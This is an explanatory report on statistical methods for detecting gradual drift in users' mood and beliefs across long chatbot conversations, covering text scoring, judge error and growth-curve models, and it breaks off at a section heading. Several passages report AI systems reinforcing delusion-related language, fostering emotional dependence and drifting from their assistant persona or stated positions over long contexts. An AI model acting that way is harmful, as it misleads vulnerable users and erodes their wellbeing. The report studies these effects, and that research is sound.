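# Statistical methods for measuring cumulative harm across long human-AI conversations

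## What is cumulative harm in a conversation?

Cumulative harm in a conversation with a chatbot is harm that arises from repeated exchanges and need not be visible in any one reply. People use chatbots for advice, company and emotional support as well as for work. The worry is that a user's beliefs or mood may shift a little at a time over dozens of turns (a turn is one user message and the assistant's reply), adding up to a change that no single reply would have caused. Finding out whether this happens is largely a statistical problem. Researchers score each message, follow the scores over time, and test whether they move in one direction and whether the assistant contributed. Many of the tools come from psychology, where researchers have long sampled people's moods repeatedly in daily life.

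Drift is a gradual, directional change in a user's beliefs or affect (mood and emotion). It is not necessarily harmful, since a grieving user whose messages grow calmer over a month has also drifted. Deciding when a measured change counts as harm requires a separate judgement about thresholds.

### What a test of single replies can miss

Most safety tests of language models send the model a prompt and grade the reply. In *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue that this format misses a class of harm. They imagine a college student who talks to an AI companion every day for several months. Each reply passes a standard safety check, yet the system gradually shapes how the student makes decisions and how much the student depends on it emotionally.

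Cumulative harm could come about in several ways. Small effects may compound, as when slightly biased answers over many interactions shape a manager's hiring decisions. Warmth that seems harmless in one exchange may foster an inappropriate attachment if it continues. Some troubling behaviour, such as a model professing human-like desires, may appear only after a few turns.

Late-appearing behaviour is the easiest of these to detect, because at least one reply is bad on its own. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable assistant behaviour, includes real conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply meets every requirement but a later one does not. Grading every reply catches these failures, which a test of only the first reply would miss. Compounding is harder to detect, because every reply may pass on its own while the replies together cause harm.

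Small effects from individual replies add up to cumulative harm only if they last. Suppose, for illustration, that each reply raises a user's confidence in a false belief by half a point on a 100-point scale, too little for any test of one reply to detect. If nothing fades, 60 replies add up to 30 points. But if a tenth of the accumulated effect wears off before each new reply, the total levels off at about 5 points, however long the conversation runs. Researchers therefore have to measure how long the effect lasts, and grading replies one by one gives no information about that.

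Ibrahim and colleagues make a second objection, which is unrelated to length. A grader can establish that a reply contains manipulative language, but not that it changed anyone's mind. Classifying the text is enough for toxic or illegal content, but harms of interaction are effects on people, so someone has to measure those effects in people. Testing with prompts written by researchers or crowdworkers also means assuming a more or less uniform user, whereas people differ in expertise and psychological state and may take the same reply quite differently. Single-reply tests can still be useful. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that once experiments have tied a pattern of language to an effect on people, testers can look for that pattern with an inexpensive static test.

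Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, make a similar distinction for harms involving emotion. They separate the harm of one wrongful output from multi-turn harm, which comes from gradual exposure and can occur even if no single output is objectionable. Their third category, long-term harm, alters a person's expectations and emotional judgement, perhaps without the person noticing. Cumulative harm, as defined above, includes both multi-turn and long-term harm. As a precedent for accumulation, they cite a recommendation algorithm that showed more than 20,000 pieces of self-harm content to a teenager who later died by suicide. The parallel is imperfect because a moderator could have flagged many of those items individually.

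The student in the companion example is hypothetical, and the argument is about what tests could miss, not how often they miss it. Some evidence has begun to come from simulations. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that delusion-related language increased over repeated exchanges between language models and simulated users built from Reddit posting histories. It suggests that individually benign responses can add up to a pattern of reinforcement.

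### Turns, sessions and calendar time

"Over time" can mean several things in a chat log. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who raises signs of mental health trouble ten times. All ten in a single conversation may reflect only curiosity about the subject, but ten spread over weekly sessions (uninterrupted periods of conversation) may point to a more serious pattern. A system that tracks only the volume of text cannot distinguish the two cases, because the amount of text is about the same in both.

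The example is an illustration rather than a finding, and its reading of the single conversation is a little too reassuring, since ten mentions of depression in one evening could also be an acute crisis. The point about measurement holds either way. Time in a log can be measured in turns, sessions or calendar days. Two hundred turns might span one night or three months, and a two-point rise in a score over those turns is much faster in the first case.

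Whether to measure time in turns or calendar days depends on the process being studied. If the text accumulating in the model's context is what matters, turns are the natural unit, and a new session may reset the count unless the system carries memories across. Calendar time is better for studying a habit or a friendship that slowly lapses. Users may also leave or lose jobs or change medication between sessions, and the log may not record it. Mitchell and colleagues add that a user's goals can change over months, so a method that assumes one fixed purpose will give misleading results for later sessions.

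The spacing of measurements also matters. In the handbook chapter *Dealing with Repeated Measures*, Gordon and Thorson (2024) show that the same five readings can come from quite different underlying curves, some with swings between the measurements. They advise matching the timescale of measurement to that of the process, but researchers working with chat logs often cannot choose how measurements are spaced.

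### Drift in the user and drift in the model

The assistant can also change during a conversation. This change, called model drift in this report, needs a separate measure because either the user or the assistant may change while the other stays constant.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, questioned models before and after a task that filled up their context, the text a model processes when it responds. "Belief" here means only the answer a model gives. After ten rounds of debate with another model on moral dilemmas and safety questions, the shift rate in stated positions was 54.7% for GPT-5 and 24.9% for Claude 4 Sonnet. GPT-5 shifted much less, by 13.5%, when it only read political texts. Stated positions tended to change early, while the models' choices of action kept changing as the conversation grew longer.

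How far a model moves from its default assistant persona seems to depend on the subject of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured this movement along a direction in the model's internal activity that separates the default persona from other characters. Another language model played the user in 100 conversations per domain, each up to 15 turns long. The models stayed close to the default in coding and writing. They moved furthest from it in philosophical conversations about AI and in therapy-like ones, where the user was working through emotional problems.

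Models can still drift in long coding sessions, though. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations on long sessions of agentic coding, in which the model works through many steps by itself, and found substantial persona drift in some. Some models drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one barely drifted. Compaction, the automatic condensing of earlier text to free up space, did not reliably reset the drift. The models were continuing transcripts produced by other systems, so how far each would drift in its own session is still unknown.

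The therapy result complicates research on users, because the conversations in which a person's mood is most likely to change are also those in which the assistant's behavior is most likely to change. If distress rises over 15 turns, by turn 15 the user is responding to a somewhat different assistant from the one at turn 1, and researchers cannot detect that difference from the user's messages alone.

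### Scores, sessions and people

The message that user $i$ sends at turn $t$ has a score $Y_{it}$, which might measure distress or conviction in some belief. The score may come from counting emotional words or from asking a second language model to rate the message. The assistant's reply in the same turn has a score $X_{it}$. The reply comes after the message, so when the user writes the message scored $Y_{it}$, the latest reply they have read is the one scored $X_{i,t-1}$. Each turn also has a session label and a clock time. Statisticians call these data nested because turns are grouped within sessions and sessions within people. A user's scores, in order, form a trajectory.

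Ordinary regression, the standard way of fitting a line through data, assumes that observations are independent after accounting for the predictors. Chat scores violate this assumption. Gordon and Thorson note that in diary data, a person's mood on Monday is likely to be closer to their own mood on Tuesday than to someone else's. Similarly, fifty messages from one gloomy user largely repeat the same information, but ordinary regression counts them as fifty separate pieces of evidence. This makes its margins of error wrong, often far too narrow, so random variation can be mistaken for a trend.

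A standard formula gives a feel for the size of the problem. Let $N$ be the total number of messages, $m$ the number per person, and $\rho$ the intraclass correlation, which is the share of all variation in the scores that comes from differences between people's averages. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent messages that would pin down an overall average equally well, is

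$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With 1,000 messages and $\rho = 0.5$, the effective sample size is about 182 if 100 users wrote 10 messages each, but only about 39 if 20 users wrote 50 each. Adding people therefore usually helps more than collecting longer logs. The formula is only a rough guide for conversations, because it uses the same correlation for every pair of a person's messages, while neighbouring messages tend to be the most alike.

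Measurements can also be correlated across people. Gordon and Thorson give the example of colleagues whose stress on a given Monday is correlated because they work at the same company. The chatbot equivalent would be a model update that reaches every user on the same day. Turns are then grouped by calendar date as well as by person, and analysts who leave out the date could mistake the effect of the update for thousands of individuals drifting at the same time.

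Pooling everyone's messages also mixes up two kinds of difference. Here are invented distress scores, from 0 to 10, for two users over five turns.

| User | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Own mean | Trend per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | +0.6 |
| Ben | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | −0.4 |

The 4-point gap between the two means is a between-person difference, with Ben generally more distressed than Ana. Each user's movement around their own mean is within-person variation, and it shows Ana getting worse and Ben improving. Ana's last score of 4 is one point above her own average and one point below the overall average of 5. Hamaker (2024), in *Intra-individual versus inter-individual variation*, describes how a score can be high by the person's own long-run standard and low by the population's. An alarm set at 6 would go off at all of Ben's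 messages and none of Ana's. A single line fitted to all ten scores rises by 0.1 per turn, which doesn't match either user's trend.

To separate a person's average level from drift, analysts split each score into the person's mean and that turn's departure from it: $Y_{it} = \bar{Y}_i + (Y_{it} - \bar{Y}_i)$. Drift depends on the order of the departures across turns.

Within-person and between-person patterns can differ in real data. *Association Between the Severity of Depressive Symptoms and Human-Smartphone Interactions* found that people tended to report more loss of interest when they were using fewer apps than was usual for them, but people who habitually used fewer apps than others showed no such risk. Similarly, data showing that heavy chatbot users are lonelier than light users cannot settle whether a given user grows lonelier in weeks of heavier use. A within-person pattern doesn't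 prove causation either. According to an article in *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science*, a changing condition in a person's life can produce a spurious within-person association.

### What carries over from ecological momentary assessment

Psychologists encountered most of these problems before chatbots existed, when using ecological momentary assessment (EMA), in which people complete repeated short self-reports during daily life, typically on a phone. *Ecological momentary assessment* (2008), a review of the method, contrasts it with the usual clinic questionnaire, which asks people to summarize the past from memory and so is prone to recall errors. EMA asks about the present moment, in people's ordinary surroundings. *Involving stakeholders in the design of ecological momentary assessment research*, which concerns smoking cessation, states that EMA usually produces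 dozens to hundreds of observations per participant, often over a few days to several weeks.

A chat log has much the same form as data from ecological momentary assessment (EMA). It has many measurements per person, unevenly spaced and correlated with one another. Its turns are nested within sessions within people, just as EMA's moments are nested within days within people. Models that estimate a separate starting level and rate of change for each person, or that let today's state depend on yesterday's, need only a series of scores with times attached, so they can run on chat data with little alteration.

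EMA researchers decide when to ask participants for data. *Combining Mobile Crowdsensing and Ecological Momentary Assessments in the Healthcare Domain* lists strategic sampling among the method's defining features, with prompts sent at random moments or after events that the researchers chose in advance. Chatbot users write when they feel like it, so someone who opens the app only on bad nights leaves a record of only bad nights. If they don't write for a fortnight, it could mean that they have recovered, gone on holiday or become much worse. The closest EMA equivalent is the event-contingent design, in which participants fill in a survey each time a particular event occurs, such as a quarrel, but the researcher still defines what counts as an event. When EMA prompts are scheduled, an unanswered prompt is at least recorded as missing.

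A chatbot's reply depends on what the user has just written, and it may comfort, agree, argue or flatter. In a log, $X_{i,t-1}$ helps produce $Y_{it}$, which then shapes $X_{it}$, so the scores mix the person's own state with the influence that the researcher is trying to measure. EMA has a weaker version of this problem. Gordon and Thorson note that frequently asking people whether they feel depressed could make them more introspective and change their mood, but a survey item stays the same whatever the last response was.

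## How is a message scored, and what does the score miss?

A chat log contains only text, so a researcher has to turn each message into a number. There are four main ways to do this: count its emotional words, run a classifier trained on labelled examples, have a language model rate it, or ask the user. The first three use the wording of a message as a stand-in for a feeling or belief. With most logs, researchers can use only these three, because nobody asked the users anything while they were chatting.

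### Counting words

A lexicon score counts the words in a message that appear on a category list, such as negative emotion. The best-known program, LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), reports that count as a percentage of all the words. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model–Derived Outputs as Psychological Measures*, note that its fixed categories make the scoring fully auditable. The same text always gets the same score, and anyone can look up which words produced it. But LIWC ignores context, so it treats negation, irony and reported speech like direct expression.

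Some dictionaries weight words instead of only counting them. *Language measures correlate with other measures used to study emotion* (2025) gives the example of "annoyed" and "furious". A counting dictionary treats each as one anger word, while a weighted dictionary gives "furious" the higher score. Rule-based dictionaries also adjust the weights for nearby words and punctuation.

Chat researchers are most likely to encounter VADER, a rule-based sentiment program built for social media posts. Its word weights come from people who rated each word out of context, according to vaderSentiment's *Resources and Dataset Descriptions*. Its rules appear in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, by Hutto, Klein and colleagues. An intensifier such as "really" directly before an emotional word strengthens its weight by 0.293. A negation among the three preceding words multiplies the weight by −0.74.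 If the message contains "but", the program halves the weights before it and multiplies those after it by 1.5. It then adds up the weights to get a total $s$ and computes $s/\sqrt{s^2+15}$, which lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose a user who is writing a pirate story with a chatbot sends this 20-word message: "I'm not sad today. My brother called me worthless yesterday. Next line for our pirate: I hate this whole crew." Suppose also that "sad", "worthless" and "hate" are on the list of negative words, each with a weight of −2.

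| Words in the message | Source of error | Word count | VADER weight after the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not sad" | Negation | 1 | +1.48 |
| "called me worthless" | Quotation | 1 | −2 |
| "I hate this whole crew" | Role-play | 1 | −2 |

The simple count gives 3 words out of 20, or 15% negative emotion, although none of the three describes how the user feels. VADER handles the negation correctly but still counts the quoted insult and the role-play as the user's own feelings. Its total is −2.52 and its final score is −0.55, which is clearly negative for someone who has just denied being sad. The quotation is some evidence about the user's mood, since the insult may well have hurt, but the word is the brother's. Role-play is harder to handle in chatbot conversations, because people write first-person fiction with chatbots and often don't mark where it begins.

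Even the negation rule fails easily. In "I don't think that I am really sad", "don't" is too far from "sad" for VADER to detect the negation, but "really" is close enough to increase the weight of "sad". The sentence scores −0.51, slightly more negative than "I am sad" at −0.46.

How often do such errors occur in real text? Sun, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *The Language of Well-Being*, describe an earlier check in which three people read 1,000 occurrences of LIWC emotion words in their original sentences. They judged about 30% of them to be wrong signals, for instance because the word had a different sense there. ("Great" is on the positive list, but "a great amount" is not a happy phrase.)

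Short messages add a second problem, which would remain even if every word on the list meant what it seemed to mean. Suppose a user's current mood leads them to use negative words at a true rate $p$ of 5%. If each word is an independent draw, the standard error of the percentage in a message of $n$ words, meaning its typical distance from the true rate, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If each word in a message independently has a 5% chance of being negative, the standard deviation of the message's score is about 4.9 percentage points for 20 words and 1.5 for 200. A 20-word message can only score in multiples of 5%, and about 36% of such messages will contain no negative words. A user whose score rises from 0% to 10% between two 20-word messages may have used two negative words by chance.

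Rarer word categories score zero even more often. Jeong and colleagues scored 15 days of spoken diaries from 279 South Korean call-centre workers, who recorded about 98 words a day. LIWC found no sadness words on 86% of days. Researchers can pool ten short messages into one 200-word text, which cuts the noise to about a third but hides any change within those ten turns.

VADER's scores depend on length in another way, because the program adds up weights instead of averaging them. A message whose weights total −2 scores −0.46, and the same message written out twice scores −0.72. If users write longer messages as a conversation goes on, their scores can become more extreme even if their mood doesn't change.

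### Classifiers and LLM judges

To build a trained classifier, researchers label a set of messages by hand, for example as distressed or not, and fit a model to reproduce the labels. They then run it on the rest of the log. The classifier usually gives a probability, which a cut-off turns into a yes or no. It can learn to distinguish "not sad" from "sad" if its training examples include enough of both. It can also learn patterns that don't hold in other kinds of text. Public posts include few messages in which people paste in someone else's email, give instructions or play a character, so a classifier's accuracy on posts is a poor guide to its accuracy on chats. Researchers need to test it again on hand-labelled messages from the conversations they mean to study.

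An LLM judge is a language model instructed to rate or label messages, and it needs no training examples. Jeong and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to act as an expert rater and score 13 features of each day's diary, such as anxiety and time pressure, from 0 (absent) to 1 (dominant). They also told it to stick to what the text expressed and to choose the lower score when in doubt. A judge with that last rule will miss more mild distress than one without it, and rewording the prompt halfway through a study would be like changing the questionnaire.

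The judge and the word count can give very different scores for categories with the same name. In the call-centre diaries, the rank correlation between their daily scores was 0.79 for references to other people, but only 0.38 for negative emotion and 0.08 for anxiety. Translation may explain part of the gap, since LIWC has no Korean dictionary and the researchers had GPT-5.2 translate the diaries into English for it. Three clinicians compared the two sets of scores without knowing which method had produced which, and preferred the judge's in 84% of decisions. They compared scores for the 104 transcripts on which the methods differed most, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary transcripts.

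It is harder to establish what a judge responds to than what a lexicon counts, but one way to investigate is to compare the judge's scores with lexicon counts. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Estimate Clinically Relevant Psychological Constructs* (2025), a language model scored psychotherapy messages for self-distance, roughly how far people step back from their own experience, and the researchers correlated those scores with 66 LIWC variables. As theory would predict, the scores were higher in messages with more words such as "she" and "they" and lower in messages with more uses of "I". They were also moderately lower in messages with more negative emotion words, so a drop in the self-distance score could partly reflect a rise in distress.

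Judges also score the same text differently from one run to the next. Researchers measure this with the intraclass correlation, which here is the share of variation in repeated ratings that comes from differences between texts rather than the judge's inconsistency. Jeong and colleagues scored 200 diary entries five times each, and the intraclass correlation for a single rating ranged from 0.81 to 0.98 across the 13 features, which is good by the standards of psychology.

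Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026), in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, got a much worse result. They had three models (GPT-4o audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash) each score 552 segments from 15 customer-service calls four times on a large set of metrics, such as the caller's emotions, engagement and intentions. Only 31 of the 213 metrics reached an intraclass correlation of 0.9 in all three models. Emotion metrics did especially poorly. Of more than 60, only three reached 0.9 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and four with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Metrics that need little interpretation, such as counts and lengths, were much more consistent.

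The two studies differ in ways that probably explain much of the gap. The call segments lasted under six seconds on average, whereas a diary entry covered a whole day. Krzemińska and colleagues also allowed their models some randomness in their output, while Jeong and colleagues set it to the minimum, and the three models are older than GPT-5.2. The requirement was also strict, since a metric failed if any model fell short. Averaging four runs raised the number of metrics that passed from 31 to 89. But chat messages are often closer in length to the call segments than to the diary entries, so researchers have good reason to score a sample several times before relying on a single run.

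Repeatability also doesn't make a score accurate. A judge that takes every joke literally will do so every time, and LIWC is perfectly repeatable. When Krzemińska and colleagues compared the values of their 31 repeatable metrics across models, only nine agreed almost perfectly for all three pairs. Upgrading from one Gemini version to the next raised the number of repeatable engagement metrics from 17 to 44 but reduced the number of repeatable personalisation metrics from 11 to 4. A study that runs for months therefore needs to keep one version of the judge throughout, or rescore the whole log when the version changes. Otherwise the upgrade may look like a sudden change in every user.

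### Asking the user

Self-report avoids the need to infer feelings from text. A chat interface could display the question "How distressed do you feel right now, from 0 to 10?" at the end of each session. Users could also rate their confidence in a particular statement, worded the same way each time, to track a belief.

Self-report has its own errors. *Scales, Reflections, and Conversations* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including people's wish to give a respectable answer, differences in how well they can name what they feel, and fatigue with frequent prompts. People may also use a scale differently as they get used to it. The call-centre workers rated their stress at 3.8 out of 10 on the first day and 3.0 on average over the whole study. Their stress may have fallen, or they may have started to use the scale differently, and the ratings alone cannot show which. Any trend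 in a chat study with self-reports and no comparison group would be open to the same doubt.

When a text score and a questionnaire disagree, the questionnaire is sometimes the source of the error. Jeong and colleagues asked their three clinicians to review 42 workers whom a model had placed on the wrong side of a questionnaire's threshold for high stress. For workers classified as highly stressed by the model but not by the questionnaire, 53% of the causes the clinicians named were limitations of the questionnaire. Half of the causes they named for the opposite disagreement were limitations of the model.

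### Do text scores track how people feel?

A score that distinguishes gloomy people from cheerful ones can still fail to track how either changes over time. Measuring drift requires tracking change within a person, but most of the evidence for word counts concerns differences between people. For example, *Sharing feelings online* (Settanni and Marengo, 2015) found that among 201 Italian adults, those with more depression and anxiety expressed negative emotions more often on Facebook.

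Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window*, tested whether emotion word counts track changes in a person's feelings over time. They combined four studies in which young adults reported their feelings several times a day and shared their Facebook posts. The number of emotion words in the posts did not predict how people said they felt, nor did those feelings predict the number of emotion words. Ratings by human judges who read the same posts consistently predicted people's feelings, so the posts contained information about mood that the word counts missed.

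The researchers also ran simulations with increasing numbers of observations. The link between emotion words and feelings eventually became statistically significant, but in three of six models it was in the wrong direction. Chat logs can contain millions of messages, enough to make almost any tiny association significant, so a small p-value is weak evidence that a score measures mood.

Sun and colleagues found much the same for speech. Their 185 students wore a recorder that captured 30 seconds of sound every nine and a half minutes, and reported their emotions four times a day. None of LIWC's emotion scores tracked those reports, either within a person or between people, though the study was probably large enough to detect even a fairly small within-person link. Research assistants who listened to the recordings did track changes in positive emotion (a standardised coefficient of 0.37)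 and, more weakly, in negative emotion (0.16). They could hear tone of voice, which a transcript lacks. Word count was more informative than the emotion lists, because people talked more when they felt happier.

Language models estimate mood better than word-list methods such as LIWC and VADER, but not well enough to replace asking people how they feel. Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) compared the methods on 7,680 short reports from 97 adolescents in *Using Natural Language Processing to Track Negative Emotions in the Daily Lives*. Within a person, GPT-4's ratings explained about 10% of the variation in negative mood on average (equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.3), while models built on LIWC and VADER explained 5% to 7%. The share explained was close to zero for some participants and above 30% for others.

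A model fitted to text from all the adolescents together explained 38% of the variation in their pooled reports, but only about 10% when evaluated separately within each person. Much of the pooled figure came from differences in how unhappy the adolescents generally were.

The same words also meant different things for different adolescents. One wrote more about family when feeling bad, while another wrote more about work. A single word list applied to everyone averages over such differences, which may be one reason it tracks individuals so poorly.

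Jeong and colleagues report the most encouraging results. Personal background and questionnaire scores, together with the length of each diary, explained 13% of the variation in daily stress. Adding the LIWC scores raised this to 17%, and adding GPT-5.2's scores instead raised it to 30%. Workers tended to report more stress on days when the model rated their speech as more negative than usual for them. Some features were related to stress only within workers or only between them. For example, workers mentioned other people more on their stressful days, but those who generally mentioned other people more were not clearly more stressed than their coworkers.

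In these two recent studies, the adolescents answered a question about the most stressful thing that had happened to them, and the workers answered midday and evening diary prompts to describe their stress. Few chatbot users get such a prompt, and a message asking for help with a spreadsheet may contain almost nothing about mood. None of the studies above used chatbot conversations. Their results are best read as a rough upper range for ordinary chat, with conversations about personal problems perhaps coming closest to it.

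### Expressed belief and held belief

Everything so far assumes that the user is sincere. A good judge will correctly label a message such as "I know they are watching me" as expressing a belief, but the user may not hold that belief. They may be writing a thriller, testing the chatbot, exaggerating, or repeating a thought that they half reject. Users also type things like "you're right, I'll drop it" to end an argument without changing their minds.

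People's reasons for writing also affect what they write. *Relationship between university students' emotional expression on tweets and subjective well-being* (2023) reports that, among 1,472 Twitter users, those who posted more for social reward used fewer negative emotion words, especially anxiety words. Chatbot users have no audience of friends to impress, but they may still hold back if they know that someone will read the log. Mitchell and colleagues raise this concern about controlled studies, whose participants know that researchers are recording them. They also warn that scores inferred from language, unless properly validated, are only weak, context-specific approximations.

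Scores can misrepresent drift because the gap between what a person feels and what they express may itself change. For example, a person's distress might stay at 6 out of 10 for a whole evening. In the first few turns they ask a guarded question about sleep, but by turn 15 they trust the chatbot enough to describe how bad things are. Every text score will rise, and even a judge that read each message perfectly would report a steep increase in expressed distress, although the person has only become more open. Measures of belief can mislead in the same way, because a user may pick up the assistant's vocabulary without adopting its view, or become bolder in stating an opinion they held all along. Subject matter can also affect scores, since twenty turns about a horror film will be full of words for fear.

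Better scoring of the text won't solve this, because the missing information isn't in the text. Researchers need a measurement from outside the conversation, such as confidence ratings before and after it, or a record of what the person went on to do. A study that has only text can still report drift, but it should describe the result as a change in what users express. DelusionScore, for example, measures delusion-related language and has been used with simulated users.

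### How errors hide drift or create it

Suppose that a judge labels each message as distressed or not. Its sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of truly distressed messages that it flags. Its specificity, $Sp$, is the share of other messages that it correctly leaves alone. If the true rate of distressed messages is $p$, the judge will on average flag

$$q = Se \cdot p + (1 - Sp)(1 - p)$$

If 5% of messages are distressed, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 14% of all messages, made up of 4.5% that are distressed and 9.5% that are not. If the true rate doubles to 10%, the judge flags 18%, with 9% from each group. The flagged rate rises by less than a third, which makes the change look smaller than it is. This happens because about two thirds of the original flags were false alarms, and the number of false alarms barely changes.

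When the two error rates are known and stay constant, rearranging the equation recovers the truth:

$$p = \frac{q - (1 - Sp)}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

The correction is sensitive to small mistakes, especially when distress is rare. If the judge's specificity is 88% but the researcher assumes 90%, a true rate of 5% comes out as 7.4%.

Constant error makes drift harder to see, but error that changes with turn number can create the appearance of drift where there is none. There is good reason to expect changing error in conversations, because judges often receive the earlier turns as context. At turn 2 there is hardly any context, while by turn 40 it may include a long account of a divorce, and the judge might then take a neutral "fine, thanks" as a sign of distress. More context can also help the judge, for example by showing that the user has been playing a character since turn 3. It is therefore hard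 to predict whether error will rise or fall. The table shows what happens if sensitivity stays at 90% and specificity moves by five points between early and late turns.

| Situation | True rate, early to late | Specificity, early to late | Flagged rate, early to late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real rise, constant judge | 5% to 10% | 90% to 90% | 14% to 18% |
| No change, judge gets worse | 5% to 5% | 95% to 90% | 9.3% to 14% |
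| Real rise, judge gets better | 5% to 10% | 90% to 95% | 14% to 13.5% |

The false drift in the second row is larger than the visible part of the real doubling in the first. In the third row, the doubling is not visible at all. A modest change in the judge can affect the result more than anything that happened to the users, and collecting more conversations would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

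Researchers can test for this problem by scoring the same message twice, once with two preceding turns and once with the whole conversation. If the labels differ systematically, the context is affecting the score. Giving the judge the same number of preceding turns every time removes one cause of the problem, but it also hides any role-play that began before those turns. It doesn't remove other causes, such as users writing messages that are shorter or rely more on what was said earlier as the conversation goes on.

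When scores are on a continuous scale, purely random error in $Y_{it}$ leaves the average slope over time unchanged and only widens its margin of error. But if researchers use a noisy score as a predictor, for example to test whether the assistant's last reply $X_{i,t-1}$ affects the user's next message, the noise shrinks the estimated effect. In a simple regression, a predictor whose variation is half noise will show about half its true effect.

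### Correcting the score with hand labels

The most dependable way to correct for the judge's errors is to have people label a random sample of the messages and use those labels to adjust the results. Two closely related methods do this. Design-based supervised learning comes from social science, where researchers wanted to use machine-made labels in regressions without the labels' errors biasing the results. Prediction-powered inference comes from statistics and machine learning.

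Let $\hat{L}_{it}$ be the judge's label for user $i$'s message at turn $t$, with 1 for distressed and 0 for not, and let $L_{it}$ be the label that a careful human reader would give. Researchers pick each message for hand-labelling with a known probability $\pi_{it}$. $R_{it}$ is 1 for the messages they pick and 0 for the others. The corrected label is

$$\tilde{L}_{it} = \hat{L}_{it} + \frac{R_{it}}{\pi_{it}}\left(L_{it} - \hat{L}_{it}\right)$$

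If the judge wrongly flags ten messages and each has a one-in-ten chance of being hand-labelled, a person will check one of them on average. When exactly one is checked, its label becomes 1 + 10 × (0 − 1), or −9, and the other nine stay at 1. A label of −9 is meaningless for a single message, but it also corrects for the nine unchecked ones, so the ten average 0, which is correct. Researchers then fit their planned model of drift to the corrected labels instead of the judge's, while still accounting for each user having contributed many messages.

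The correction relies on random selection, so it works whatever pattern the judge's errors follow, even if they grow with turn number. In the second row of the table above, hand labels would show that the judge's estimate is about 4 points too high in early turns and 9 points too high in late ones. Subtracting these errors gives 5% in both periods and removes the false trend.

The sample has to be drawn from the whole log, because checking only the messages that the judge flagged reveals its false alarms but none of the cases it missed. Researchers may pick more late turns or more flagged messages, as long as every message has some chance of selection and they record that chance.

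Whether the judge is then worth using depends on its accuracy. Suppose people label 200 messages from a very large log in which the true rate is 5%. Using only those labels gives a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Adding a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity cuts that to about 0.9. If the specificity is 90% instead, the standard error rises to 2.1, which is worse than having no judge, because there are so many false alarms to correct. Refinements of both methods avoid this by relying less on a judge whose labels predict the human ones poorly.

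Hand labels also need checking. If the human readers see the whole conversation up to each message, they may read late messages differently from early ones for the same reasons as the judge, and the correction will then reproduce their drift. Researchers can check for this by giving some readers a short extract and others the full conversation, then comparing their labels. The readers are still judging text, so their labels correct the score towards what a careful person would take the message to express. They can't distinguish a user who has changed their mind from one who still holds a belief but has stopped mentioning it.

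## How does a growth curve measure drift?

Once every message has a score, researchers can fit a growth curve, a multilevel regression that gives each user their own starting level and rate of change. They can use it to estimate both the average drift and how much drift differs between users. A single line through everyone's messages can hide opposite trends, as it did for Ana and Ben.

### The two-level model

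In the simplest growth curve, each user's scores scatter around a straight line:

$$Y_{it} = b_{0i} + b_{1i}t + e_{it}$$

As before, $Y_{it}$ is the message's score. The intercept $b_{0i}$ is the height of the user's line at time zero, and the slope $b_{1i}$ is how much the line rises or falls per turn. The residual $e_{it}$ is the gap between the message's score and the line. It includes the effects of passing moods, the message's subject and any scoring error.

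A second level describes how the lines differ between people:

$$b_{0i} = \beta_0 + u_{0i}, \qquad b_{1i} = \beta_1 + u_{1i}$$

The average user starts at $\beta_0$ and drifts by $\beta_1$ per turn. User $i$ departs from those averages by a random intercept, $u_{0i}$, and a random slope, $u_{1i}$. Analysts usually assume that both are normally distributed around zero. They estimate the standard deviations of the random intercepts ($\tau_0$), the random slopes ($\tau_1$) and the residuals ($\sigma$), as well as the correlation between $u_{0i}$ and $u_{1i}$.

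Studies usually emphasize the average slope $\beta_1$, but $\tau_1$ matters just as much for cumulative harm. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the average slope is zero and $\tau_1$ is 0.01. About 16% of users then rise by more than 0.01 per turn, which adds up to more than 0.33 between turn 1 and turn 34. Just as many fall that fast, so the average slope doesn't reveal either group.

*A Change Would Do You Good…or Would It?*, a study of depressive symptoms in adolescent girls, found no significant average trend over 18 months. The model fitted better when each girl had her own slope, but the differences in slope were small and accounted for very little of the variation in symptoms.

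The correlation between intercepts and slopes also shows whether users' starting scores are related to how they change. *Trajectories of Child and Caregiver Positive Coping*, which followed families after a brief therapy, found that family members who started with poorer coping improved more. In chat data, the same pattern in distress scores could mean that distressed users calm down while calm users get worse. It could also arise because users who start near the top of the scale have little room to rise.

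### Time zero and the spacing of messages

The intercept describes users at time zero, so analysts should put time zero at a moment they care about. If they number the turns from 0, $\beta_0$ is the average level at the first turn, and if they then subtract 20 from each number, it becomes the average level at the twenty-first. *Trajectories of Children's Executive Function After Traumatic Brain Injury* sets time zero at one year after the injury, because most recovery happens within that year. Moving time zero leaves the slope of a straight line unchanged, but it changes the spread of the intercepts and their correlation with the slopes, so two studies of the same data can report different correlations.

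Growth curves don't need evenly spaced measurements, because analysts can enter the actual time of each message. Many analysts don't do this. *The current practice of latent growth curve modeling* (Miller, Ferrer and Ghisletta, 2025) reviewed 441 published studies that used growth curves. In 378 of them, people's measurement times could have differed within the same round of data collection, and 361 of those studies apparently made no correction for it. The correction is easier with chat logs, which usually record when each message arrived. Users can also contribute different numbers of turns, although this causes problems if people leave early for reasons related to their scores.

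### Residuals that resemble their neighbours

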